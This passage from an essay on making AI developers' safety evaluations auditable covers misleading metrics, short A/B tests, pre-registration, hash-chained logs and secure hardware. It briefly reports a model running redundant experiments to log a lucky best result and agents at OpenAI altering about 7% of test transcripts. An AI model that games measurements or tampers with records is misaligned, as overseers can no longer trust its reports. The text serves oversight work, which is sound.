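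Proxies that are ratios can also mislead because their denominators can change. When Microsoft moved a section of its news page higher up, the number of clicks rose, but the share of views that led to a click fell by 40% because many more people were seeing the section. Similarly, suppose an update makes a chatbot so agreeable that people go from 10 conversations a week to 20, while the share of harmful conversations falls from 2% to 1.5%. The developer could truthfully report that the rate of harm fell by 25%, but each person would have an average of 0.3 harmful conversations a week instead of 0.2, an increase of 50%.

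Averages can also hide harm to a small group. If an update pleases 98% of users and harms the 2% who are in a crisis, its approval rating will probably go up. OpenAI said it had come to recognise how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had not been a main focus of its safety work. Microsoft's system automatically searches for groups that react differently from the rest.

### Tests that end too soon

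People often respond to a change because it is new. In one Microsoft experiment, a new feature increased clicks, but the increase shrank quickly from day to day, which suggested a novelty effect. When an effect fades like this, the result depends largely on the length of the test. For example, if a new version of a chatbot gains six points of approval on its first day and one point less each day after that until the gain reaches zero, the average gain is three points in a one-week test and 0.75 points in a four-week test.

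Harms can follow the opposite pattern, starting small and growing over time. In A/B testing, this is called a primacy effect. If the share of users who rely unhealthily on a chatbot rises by 0.1 percentage points a day, the increase averages 0.4 points over the first week but reaches nine points by the ninetieth day. A developer that tests for one week would then measure the benefit when it is largest and the harm when it is smallest. One week is a common length, and was the minimum that Microsoft recommended for typical experiments on its search engine. A chart of the effect on each day can reveal either pattern if the test lasts long enough.

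OpenAI's first explanation for the GPT-4o failure was of this kind. It said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This explanation is probably incomplete. OpenAI saw that the model was misbehaving after about two days of monitoring the full release, so the problem did not take months to develop. A longer A/B test with the same ratings might have produced equally good results. OpenAI did not state how long the test lasted or how many people took part, and an auditor would need both numbers to judge how much the length mattered.

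OpenAI also planned to let some users opt in to early versions and comment on them before a release. This could reveal problems, but volunteers are likely to be unusually enthusiastic about the product, so their ratings would be weak evidence of how everyone else will respond.

### Judging the evidence as a whole

The GPT-4o failure is a good argument for what companies call holistic judgement, in which someone weighs all the evidence without a fixed formula. The testers who thought the model felt slightly off had noticed a problem that didn't show up in any of the metrics. OpenAI concluded that it should have paid more attention to them, and it committed to blocking releases because of such impressions even when A/B tests look good. A company bound by a formula based on the A/B test would have made the same mistake.

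Developers also fall back on judgement because their models become too capable for the tests. Mythos Preview passed so many of Anthropic's research benchmarks that the company stopped using them to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also found that its models' rate of improvement had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on when it took the recent period to begin. Under the company's policy, roughly doubling the pace of AI progress counts as dangerous if AI is the cause, but Anthropic attributed the increase to other causes.

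Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the line mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers in daily work. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who oversees the company's safety policy, made this judgement. Anthropic called the judgement informed, but said its basis was hard to make "legible" because the model did so well on anything clear enough to serve as a formal test.

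Anthropic published some examples of the model's failures. In one, the model finished speeding up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a lucky measurement that it could record as a new best. Anthropic picked the examples because they seemed representative and were easy to share. They show that the model made mistakes no good researcher would make, but not how often it made them. A random sample of the model's work would have been better evidence.

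If a company has a written rule for making a decision, an auditor can check whether the company followed it. Without one, the auditor can confirm that the company looked at the evidence but not that the evidence led to the decision. OpenAI gave favourable numbers more weight than its testers' doubts, and Anthropic gave an officer's impressions more weight than benchmarks that could no longer rule out danger. There was a case for each choice at the time. But a developer that decides which evidence matters most after seeing the results can justify a release with almost any mixture of results. For example, if a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on each of five independent tests, it has a 67% chance of looking safe on at least one.

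Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was relying on "vibes and holistic ad hoc conclusions" for that model. He agreed with the decision to release it under the existing safeguards and thought other companies' systems were worse.

Words such as "low" cause a similar problem. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that there seems to be no strict definition separating "very low" risk from "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved from "very low" to "low" for misaligned models in response to recent cybersecurity incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the company had overlooked the platforms on which contractors give feedback on its models, and now considers the February risk "low" instead of "very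 low". Anthropic deserves credit for revising a rating in public, but if neither phrase corresponds to a range of probabilities, an auditor cannot say how large the error was, or whether the new rating is right.

Developers can turn some judgements into scores. In its August report, Anthropic introduced CoBench, a test of how many past technical problems at the company a model can diagnose. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully replace its research staff, and its most capable internal model scored 62.8%. An auditor can recompute that score and ask why the company chose 85%, and whether it did so before seeing any results. The auditor would also need to know that Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, because 85% is harder to reach on the remaining problems than on the full set.

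Where no score is possible, a company can still write down who will decide, what finding would change the decision and whose objections can stop a release. Anthropic already does part of this. A separate team criticises the capability assessment before the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive decide. An auditor could read those criticisms and the replies. The auditor could also give the same evidence to several outside experts without telling them the company's conclusion. If the experts' conclusions differed widely, the company's conclusion would depend heavily on who drew it.

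A written rule can leave plenty of room for judgement. For example, OpenAI could require that if several testers independently report a problem that no existing test measures, the release waits until someone has built a test for it. An auditor could check whether the company had followed that rule, and the rule might well have delayed the GPT-4o update.

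## Pre-registration and the experiments nobody reports

Two hypothetical labs have models that are equally easy to jailbreak, with 5% of attempts succeeding. Each lab will release its model if a test of 100 attempts produces no more than two successes. The first lab runs one test, which gives it about a 12% chance of passing. The second runs twenty, with different prompts each time, and publishes the one with the fewest successes, which gives it about a 92% chance. If both pass, their reports will read the same and contain only true statements.

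Suppose two labs each report a safety test based on 100 transcripts. The first lab ran only that test and got a lucky result, while the second ran twenty tests and published only the best one. An auditor could read every transcript behind either report without finding anything wrong. Repeating the test would probably give about five successes for each model, which would suggest that both published figures were too low but would not show why. Only a register of every experiment started would reveal the nineteen tests that the second lab left out. The register needs a result for each experiment, or a reason why there is none. A good plan for the published test is not enough, because the second lab could have written an equally good plan for each of its twenty tests.

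Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, by the paper's count. Some of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena, which runs the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any developer can submit as many private versions as the site has capacity for. That reasonably answers the charge of favouritism, but readers still can't see how many versions a company tried. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently, which would make the leaderboard a register of the versions tested.

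Statistics can only partly make up for a missing register. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate how many hidden versions a company could have tried before its published lead stopped being statistically significant. In one illustration, where the scores of any two versions have a correlation of at least 0.56, a lead remains significant if the company tried up to 17 versions, but not if it tried 27. The correlation matters because similar versions give a company fewer independent chances at a high score. In the paper's examples, 27 related versions are equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones. But the method cannot estimate how many versions the company tried, and outsiders don't know the correlation either.

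With a register, an auditor can count every attempt against a developer. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a proposal for checking whether AI agents have made real discoveries, sets a limit on the overall chance of a false positive and divides it among the planned audits. Every audit that starts uses up its share, even if nobody finishes it. Under such a rule, a developer would gain nothing by quietly abandoning a safety test that was going badly.

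### What a plan has to fix

Pre-registration means recording an experiment's hypotheses, outcome measures, analysis and stopping rule in a dated document before anyone sees the data. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, says researchers usually upload this plan to a public repository that timestamps it. The repository can keep the plan hidden until the researchers choose to release it. They can still depart from the plan or explore the data in other ways, but readers can see which results came from the planned analysis.

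A safety experiment also needs a fixed model version and a threshold that would change a decision. Here is what a plan for a jailbreak test might contain:

| The plan fixes | Example | What the developer could do otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | One set of weights, with the instructions and filters intended for release | Test several versions and report the safest |
| Tasks | 3,000 prompts drawn at random from a named collection | Drop the kinds of prompt that work |
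| Outcome | The share of prompts that get a harmful answer within ten tries | Switch to success on the first try |
| Scoring | Two graders follow a written guide, and a third settles disagreements | Tighten the definition of "harmful" |
| Exclusions | Only software crashes, with one repeat for each | Look for faults only in unwelcome runs |
| Sample size | All 3,000 prompts | Choose a test too small to find much |
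| Stopping rule | No analysis until every run has finished | Stop while the result looks good |
| Decision threshold | Delay the release if more than eight prompts succeed | Decide afterwards what is tolerable |

The threshold is eight because the largest failure rate the developer will accept is 0.5%, and nine successes in 3,000 would put the 95% upper limit just above that.

Vague entries in a pre-registration leave the developer free to choose later. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) provides a template for experiments that use language models. Researchers use it to specify the full prompts and settings, what counts as an invalid answer, and how they will handle one, such as by rerunning once with identical settings. The rule for choosing the model has to be precise enough for a third party to apply.

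Few AI evaluations come close to this. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its safety scores, calls pre-registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". The study was itself pre-registered, with a list of 29 choices that could affect its analysis, and it found that the scoring method alone could create or reverse an apparent safety result. In *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues found no link to a pre-registration for any of the 635 benchmarks in their database. Some may have been pre-registered anyway, since the team collected most of the data automatically from sources that may not record such links.

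Even after results are published, readers often can't tell what would have counted as failing. *PRML* is a funding proposal from a small Estonian company that makes software for registering evaluations. It reports that a reader can work out the decision rule in three of 29 published case studies from a Singapore government programme for testing AI. The company has an interest in finding a gap, but it published its assessment of each document, so others can check the count.

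### The evidence from medicine

Drug companies have a similar incentive to publish their favourable trials, and researchers have measured the effect. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared published articles with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies had to register trials with the FDA if they wanted to use them to get a drug approved, so its records included the unpublished ones.

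The FDA's files covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished, 11 appeared in articles that made the result look positive, and three appeared as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA considered 51% of all 74 positive. Checking the published articles for errors would not have revealed the 22 missing trials.

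Registration also seems to change what researchers find. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, when researchers registered their main outcome in advance, only two did. Registration may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary treatment had also improved and left less room for new drugs to help. In AI safety, registration might instead lead to more reports of significant effects, since the results a developer would prefer to leave out are those that show danger.

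A register does little good if nobody compares it with the published results. In *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals against their registered plans. In 58 of the trials, they found discrepancies serious enough to write to the journal. The 67 articles omitted 354 registered outcomes and added 357 undisclosed new ones, years after leading journals had begun to require registration. A developer that registered its safety tests could switch outcomes in the same way, so an auditor would have to compare the plan with the report line by line.

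### OpenAI's internal thresholds

OpenAI says it pre-registers some of its thresholds, but it has kept them private. During the methodology review of gpt-oss, METR asked for clear criteria for classing a model as "High" capability. OpenAI first described a "holistic process" that weighs test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, why it had chosen them or how it had registered them.

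The statement may well be true, and private thresholds can be useful inside a company, because staff can object when a manager tries to move one. But METR had no way to check whether the thresholds predated the results, or whether crossing one would have changed anything. OpenAI's o3 had beaten experts on three of the four biology tests, so it would have reached "High" under a threshold of three tests but not under a threshold of all four.

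METR had also compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version when discussing these criteria. OpenAI considers its drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison. METR agreed, and reports that its conclusions did not change.

METR thinks a developer would ideally publish its thresholds and not update them for each new model. Since new tests keep appearing, METR suggests, as a compromise, that the developer update its thresholds regularly and share them with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. OpenAI could easily have done this, because METR's reviewers had already signed a nondisclosure agreement and seen unpublished details of the experiments.

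### How to seal a plan without publishing it

A developer that doesn't want to show its plan to anyone can still prove later that the plan existed on a certain date. The method is called a hash commitment:

1. The developer writes the plan and adds a long random number at the end.
2. It puts the file through a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any file into a fingerprint of 64 characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the plan.
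3. It publishes the fingerprint and gets an independent service to record the time.
4. It runs the experiment.
5. It publishes the plan, including the random number. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint and see whether it matches.

The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the plan. Without it, outsiders who knew everything in the plan except a whole-number threshold from 1% to 100% could compute the fingerprints of all 100 possible plans and see which one matched.

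*Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM* (2026) sealed its plan on 4 August 2026 with timestamps from outside services. The file is 101,629 bytes long and its fingerprint begins e3a64ce6. Readers can check both with short commands. The plan includes a statement that it contains no results. This was no longer true of the finished study, but the authors reproduced the sentence unchanged because correcting it would have changed the fingerprint.

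The timestamp on a pre-registration has to come from someone other than the researchers, and it has to come before the first results. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) gives fingerprints for 16 planning documents but takes the times from the authors' own computer, so it offers the list "as a record, not as proof". *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) recorded its fingerprints in the Bitcoin blockchain. For three parts of the study, the record appeared between 5 and 22 minutes after the first results, so readers have to trust the authors' logs for the order of events.

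A valid commitment proves that this exact plan existed by the recorded time, but not that it was the only plan. A developer could seal twenty plans with different thresholds, run the test, and reveal only a plan that the model had passed. To prevent this, a register has to show how many plans the developer sealed and require the developer to open all of them by a deadline.

A commitment also doesn't prove that the developer wrote the plan before seeing the data. A developer could run the test, write a plan to suit the results and then seal it. The *PRML* proposal claims that its software proves "the bar was locked first", but acknowledges that it has no standard way yet to link a sealed plan to evidence from the run. Without that link, the software can show when a developer fixed the threshold, but not that the test came later.

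The best protection is to pre-register an experiment for the next suitable model to be released. Thomas and colleagues propose this because researchers can rerun an already released model as often as they like, so an ordinary pre-registration offers little protection. They first tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 14 existing models, using tasks where the true answer was known, and looked for combinations that produced a false result. They then registered the procedure and repeated it on six models released later. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false result on the previous model, six did not do so on the first new one, Grok 4.20. Across all 20 models, about 73% of the false results did not carry over to the next model. Some of this may be chance, because in one task a shift of three percentage points on 100 items was enough to count as a false result.

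A developer already has access to its own model, so it could run an experiment before registering the plan for it. To limit this, an auditor could choose the test prompts at random after the developer has sealed its plan. The developer could still have practised on similar prompts, but it could not have picked a set that happened to give a good result.

### The study that Meta stopped

A company can report selectively before it has anything to publish, by stopping a study whose early results it dislikes. US school districts accuse Meta of doing this in a lawsuit against several social media companies. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes Project Mercury, in which Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to study what happens when people stop using Facebook. According to internal documents quoted in the filing,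 people who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison.

The filing alleges that Meta then called off further work and attributed the findings to the "existing media narrative" about the company. Carrier Management (2025) adds that a staff member privately insisted the conclusions were valid. The American Bazaar reports that the school districts also allege Meta later told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

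Meta rejects this account. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because the method was flawed. According to Legal Reader, he described the study as a pilot to test whether the researchers could overcome expectation effects, and said they could not. Firstpost reports that he also criticised a journalist for mentioning only at the end of a long thread that the account relied on the plaintiffs' context.

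These are allegations from one side of a lawsuit, and Meta's scientific objection is serious. People who give up Facebook know they have done so, and those who have heard it is bad for them may report feeling better for that reason alone. But the flaw was foreseeable, and a company has more reason to act on it when the result is unwelcome. Meta could have set out in a dated plan what the pilot had to show for the work to continue. If it had stopped under a rule it wrote before seeing the data, its explanation would be much more convincing. A public register would at least have shown that the study had started and Meta had ended it, five years before the filings became news.

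### Objections

Recording a plan takes almost no time, though developers, who often test models in a hurry, may object that registration would slow them down. The rules for one experiment in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026) went on record 18 seconds before the run began. Writing the plan takes longer, but the developer has to make most of the same choices anyway. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute has said it uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations. Requiring an authority to approve plans could add more delay, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), which proposes such approval for high-risk research, argues that automation could make the process much faster than the review of drug trials.

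A plan written in haste may also be wrong. In *Trust, but Validate the Instrument*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) set out to test whether security information helps AI models write tests that catch flaws in chip designs. In their second attempt, the AI provider rejected the first eight requests because of a formatting fault. The researchers fixed the fault, froze a new plan and completed 1,860 requests, but only nine answers passed the final checks. The requests had left out one of the rules that the checks enforced. The researchers kept all the failed runs on record and published no estimate of the effect, rather than analysing the nine good answers or blaming the models for the other 1,851. A small pilot through the whole process would have revealed the mistake with fewer requests.

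A model can also exceed the capabilities a plan anticipated, as Claude Opus 4.6 did when it passed most of the benchmark thresholds Anthropic had set. Developers can handle this with dated amendments. In *Auditable AI-Assisted Research Writing* (2026), each amendment records whether the person proposing it had already seen the relevant results. If so, the researchers must report the results under both the old rule and the new one. A plan can also name a fallback in advance. Anthropic could have planned to survey its staff if the benchmarks stopped being informative, and specified how many yes answers would count against the model.

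A change to a pre-registered plan can weaken a study even when an amendment discloses it. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* planned to have a lawyer review how serious each error was, but instead used two AI systems that could see the original classifications. The paper disclosed the change, so readers can give that part of the study less weight.

Some people worry that registration discourages exploration. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post, says that choosing the type of model in advance can be "needlessly restrictive". It proposes a two-part plan and has researchers complete the first part before training anything. Exploration is essential in safety testing because people looking for new attacks cannot list them beforehand. They don't need to register a search to show that a danger exists, since one working attack is enough. A developer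 needs the registered test when it wants to claim that attacks are rare. It can explore first, write a plan based on what it learned, and then run the planned test on new prompts.

The most difficult objection is that some plans need to stay secret. A public plan for a bioweapons test could help an attacker, and a model might learn the questions if they ended up in its training data. Depositing plans confidentially solves much of this. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) filed fingerprints of its files with a public registry at four stages, kept the entries private until the paper was released, and then made them public. A developer could deposit the plan itself with an auditor or a government body, which could check immediately that the developer had deposited only one plan.

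Redacting a dangerous question from a plan changes the plan's fingerprint. *ContextEcho* (2026) replaced author names in six of its 15 planning documents for anonymous review, and those six copies no longer match the published fingerprints, although the originals do. A developer could avoid this problem by sealing each part of its plan separately, then revealing the sample size and threshold to everyone and the questions only to an auditor.

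### Proposals for AI evaluations

PREP-Eval is the most detailed of the current proposals. It divides an evaluation into six phases: setting goals, designing the evaluation, planning the project, collecting data, analysing the data and drawing conclusions. Evaluators register the plan at the end of the third phase. At the end of the sixth, they file a final report that explains every departure from the plan. They can publish the plan or share it only with a review board or another trusted group.

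Carro and colleagues also address what they call covert "post-registration", in which someone finishes a study and then registers it as if it were new. They suggest that reviewers comment on the plan before the work begins. If a reviewer insists on even a small change to the method, a developer that has already collected its data can't comply without starting again. This safeguard needs reviewers with the time and authority to demand changes.

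Other proposals cover particular parts of the process. Reuel and colleagues propose a checklist that has evaluators register once before building a test and again before running it, and record the scores they expect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) recommends that developers specify the types of harm, the smallest failure rate the test should detect, the sampling method and the decision criteria before deciding whether to release a model. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors pre-register their own evaluations, which would stop an auditor from choosing a test after seeing which one made the company look bad.

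Proposals for pre-registering AI evaluations mostly concern the plan for one evaluation, so a lab could follow them, run twenty tests and publish only its best result. A register of every experiment would need a definition of an experiment. Developers test models automatically throughout training, and listing every run by hand would be impractical. One workable rule would be for developers to register any test they might cite in a release decision and let software log the rest. A developer could still try a test informally and register it only after seeing a good result. To catch that, an auditor would need records of what the company's computers ran and a reason to believe that nobody had edited them.

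## Records that an auditor can trust

An audit trail is a time-stamped record of who did what to an experiment and its data, kept so that later changes are visible. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018), FDA's guidance for drug manufacturers, also requires in its definition that a computer generate the trail. An inspector can then work out who created, changed or deleted each record without relying on anyone's memory or notes.

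An auditor needs the records of a safety experiment to be authentic, unaltered and complete. A record is authentic if the stated process produced it, for example if a transcript came from the named model in the named test. It is unaltered if nobody has changed it since. A set of records is complete if it covers everything that happened, including runs that crashed or gave unwelcome results.

Records can be authentic and unaltered without being complete. Suppose a developer wants to show that its model resists at least 98 of 100 planted instructions. On Monday the model resists 94. Staff label this a warm-up, and the test software deletes warm-up transcripts after a day. On Thursday, at the third attempt, the model resists 98, and the developer gives the auditor those 100 transcripts. The software signed each transcript as it wrote it, and nobody has altered them since, but the auditor cannot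 tell from them that the model fell short on Monday.

Some drug laboratories have done much the same. They ran a real sample as if they were only checking the equipment, so they knew whether the sample would pass before the official test. The FDA prohibits repeating a test until it gives the desired result, which it calls "testing into compliance". Laboratories must keep all their data, including obvious errors and failures. Even if a laboratory has a sound scientific reason to exclude a result, it must keep the original on file with the investigation that justified the exclusion.

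### What one safety test should leave behind

An auditor of a single AI safety test would want at least these records:

| Record | What it contains | What an auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model fingerprint | A hash of the exact weights | Whether the developer released the model it tested |
| Configuration | Instructions, tools, filters, computing budget and number of attempts | Whether the set-up fits the claim |
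| Code version | The exact test software and questions | Whether the test changed between runs |
| Run list | A number for every run, including crashed and abandoned ones | Whether any runs are missing |
| Transcripts | Everything the model received, wrote and did | Whether the scores match what happened |
| Scorer outputs | The verdict on each run, with the scorer's version and instructions | Whether the developer scored all runs alike |
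| Manual overrides | The old and new score, who changed it, when and why | Whether staff mostly changed unwelcome scores |
| Analysis code | The program that produced the published number, and earlier versions of its output | Whether the number follows from the scores |
| Sign-offs | Who approved the result, when, and what they had read | Whether anyone reviewed it before approving it |

The software should assign each run a number as the run starts. If it assigns numbers only when runs finish, a run that crashes leaves no gap in the sequence. The FDA similarly recommends bound notebooks with numbered pages, because a missing page is easy to spot. It also expects laboratories to save data after each step instead of at the end of a batch, and to investigate aborted runs.

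The format of the records matters too. A chemist can reprocess data from some laboratory instruments to make a peak indicating an impurity look smaller, and a printout preserves only the version the chemist chose. The FDA therefore requires laboratories to keep the original electronic file. A spreadsheet of final scores has the same weakness as a printout, because it doesn't show whether the developer tried three scorers and kept the most lenient.

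### What A/B testing platforms and drug trials record

The software that companies use for A/B tests produces many of these records automatically. The platforms that Larsen and colleagues describe assign users, write up the results and keep track of overlapping experiments. The measurements typically begin as logs of individual events, such as clicks, which the software adds up for each user, so someone with access can trace a reported average back to the events behind it. But a safety test that a researcher runs from a personal script may leave only what the researcher chose to save. A developer could prevent this by having staff run every test they might cite on one shared platform.

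Companies built A/B testing platforms to help them make product decisions, so the usual checks are meant to catch accidental errors and may not reveal that an employee edited the logs.

US drug regulators also try to prevent deliberate changes. *Controls for closed systems* (21 CFR 11.10, eCFR) requires companies to use secure, computer-generated audit trails for electronic records. A change must not hide the earlier entry. The company must keep the trail at least as long as the record and let the FDA inspect and copy it.

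The FDA's *Electronic Systems, Electronic Records, and Electronic Signatures in Clinical Investigations* (2024) describes how audit trails work in drug trials. Each entry must give the date and time, the person who made the change, the old and new values, and the reason where one applies. For an AI test, an entry might record that user 17 changed the score of run 212 from "harmful" to "harmless" at 14:05 on 3 June because the model had only quoted a news report. The trail needs to record only deliberate actions, such as saving or deleting, not every keystroke. Only administrators should be able to change the system's clock, and the system should record when they do.

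The guidance also recommends logging who opened any file that reveals which treatment participants received. An AI developer could log who looked at test results and when. An auditor could then check whether the person who changed a scoring rule partway through a test had already seen how the model was doing.

In practice, the requirements are looser than the regulation's wording. The FDA says it will use discretion in enforcing the rule on audit trails, and it advises companies to assess the risks to decide where they need one. The law firm Alston & Bird (2018) reported that the FDA had issued a growing number of warning letters about data integrity since 2014. Some companies had discarded results or left out failures, and some had disabled audit trails during inspections. At others, people had signed for reviews they had not done.

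### How a hash-chained log works

A developer can make changes to a log much easier to detect by linking its entries with hashes, the same fingerprints that it could use to seal a plan. Each new entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it. Here is a log with three entries, using invented fingerprints shortened to four characters:

| Entry | Text | Previous fingerprint | This entry's fingerprint |
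|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00: test started | None | a41c |
| 2 | 09:30: run 1, 9 of 100 attacks succeeded | a41c | 9be2 |
| 3 | 10:00: run 2, 2 of 100 attacks succeeded | 9be2 | 03d7 |

1. The software writes entry 1 and computes its fingerprint, a41c.
2. It writes entry 2, copies a41c into it, and computes a fingerprint of the whole entry, 9be2.
3. It writes entry 3, copies 9be2 into it, and gets 03d7.
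4. It sends 03d7 to someone outside the team.

Suppose an employee later changes the 9 in entry 2 to a 1. The fingerprint of entry 2 becomes, say, 5f08, which no longer matches the 9be2 in entry 3. The employee could replace 9be2 with 5f08, but then the fingerprint of entry 3 would no longer match the outsider's copy, 03d7. Deleting run 1, moving it or inserting another run before run 2 would also change the final fingerprint. This one short code lets the outsider detect changes anywhere in the log up to that point without learning what the log contains.

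Without the fourth step, the employee could recompute every fingerprint from entry 2 onwards in a fraction of a second, and the new log would look consistent. Even with this step, if the software sends a fingerprint only at midnight, the employee has until then to rewrite the day's entries.

A hash chain can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it, or that the software logged every run. *From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026), an evaluation of software for controlling AI agents by the software's own developer, illustrates this limit. It reports that the software passed all 1,027 of its unit tests and gives cryptographic identifiers for the evidence. Creadore acknowledges, however, that the raw transcripts of the individual tests are unavailable and that hashes "are not third-party certification".

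### Why copies must be outside the team's control

A fingerprint can show that a log has changed, but it cannot restore the original. An auditor therefore needs a full copy of the log that the people under audit cannot edit or delete. The FDA recommends keeping backups in a separate, secure location and giving control of the system to people who are not responsible for the records' content. At an AI company, the security team could store the model-testing team's logs and let the testers add entries but not change or remove them.

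This arrangement protects against a researcher who wants a better result, but not against an executive who can give orders to both teams. When an auditor is checking the whole company, someone outside it should hold a copy of the records. Some transcripts, such as those from a bioweapons test, are too sensitive to share, so the company could keep them and deposit only their cryptographic fingerprints. It could still destroy the transcripts, but it could not replace them without the auditor noticing.

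The model being tested may also change the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents under test at OpenAI had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts that outside investigators evaluated. Developers therefore need to capture their records from outside the test environment.

### Looking for missing runs

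An auditor has to compare the records with something else to find out whether they are complete. A gap in the run numbers is the simplest sign of a missing test, but a test that staff ran on another system wouldn't leave one. The auditor can also compare the log with the amount of computing the project used. If the log lists 40 runs that used an average of three hours on a GPU (the type of chip that runs most large models), those runs account for 120 GPU-hours. If the company's scheduling system recorded 200 GPU-hours for the project, the auditor can ask the developer to explain the other 80, which may have an innocent explanation such as debugging. If the developer rents its computers, the cloud provider's bill is better evidence than the developer's own scheduling records, because the developer can't edit the provider's copy.

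Computing records are most useful for finding long tests that use a lot of computing. Sending 100 jailbreak prompts to a model uses so little that nobody would notice it among a large company's other work. An auditor can also compare the log with calendars, messages and what staff remember, but none of these would reliably expose a small test that people wanted to hide. Brundage and colleagues think audits able to rule out serious deception by a developer are not yet feasible.

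### How many records to check

A large test can produce more transcripts than anyone can read, so an auditor has to check a random sample. If 5% of the records are wrong, each check has a 95% chance of missing the problem. The chance that 59 checks all miss it is 0.95^59, or just under 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong record. For the same chance, the auditor needs about 300 checks if 1% of the records are wrong, and about 3,000 if 0.1% are.

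A random sample of 59 records works about as well for a test with a million records as for one with 10,000. The auditor should choose the sample, and only after the developer has deposited the log's final fingerprint. Otherwise the developer could alter the chosen records before depositing the fingerprint.

A random sample is good at finding widespread faults, such as a scorer that misreads certain answers, but it can easily miss a single important change. In the jailbreak test planned earlier, nine successes in 3,000 prompts would delay the release. If there were exactly nine, changing one of those scores to a failure would avoid the delay. An auditor who checked 59 of the 3,000 records would have only about a 2% chance of seeing the changed one.

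The auditor should check every record where a change is most likely or would matter most, and sample the rest. For most tests, that means reading all the manual overrides, excluded runs and crashes. If the audit trail is sound, nobody can change a score without leaving an override, and there may be only a few dozen overrides to read. Sampling can't reveal missing runs, because the auditor can only sample records that exist.

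### Secure hardware

A developer may refuse to let its model's weights leave the company, while an auditor may want to keep the test questions secret so that the developer can't train the model on them. Secure hardware can run the test without revealing the weights to the auditor or the questions to the developer.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes the two main components, trusted execution environments and remote attestation. A trusted execution environment is a region of a computer that the hardware isolates so that even the operating system cannot read what is inside. In remote attestation, the chip signs a report about the software it is running, using a key that people elsewhere can trace back to the chip's manufacturer.

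Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combined these to produce a signed test result:

1. The hardware starts an isolated environment and signs a fingerprint of the software inside it.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature. The developer then sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor sends the test code and questions.
3. The environment runs the test.
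4. It signs a statement that links the score to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions, and publishes the statement in a public log.

Users can also later get signed confirmation that the model answering them is the one that was scored. This would prevent a developer from testing one version and releasing another.

The prototype was slow and expensive because it ran on ordinary processors instead of GPUs. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 cost on a GPU. Similar processors without the protection cost $2.61, and the paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the ratio of that cost to the GPU's. The team also had to compress the model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 58.9% for the full version on a GPU, so the signed score did not describe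 the full model.

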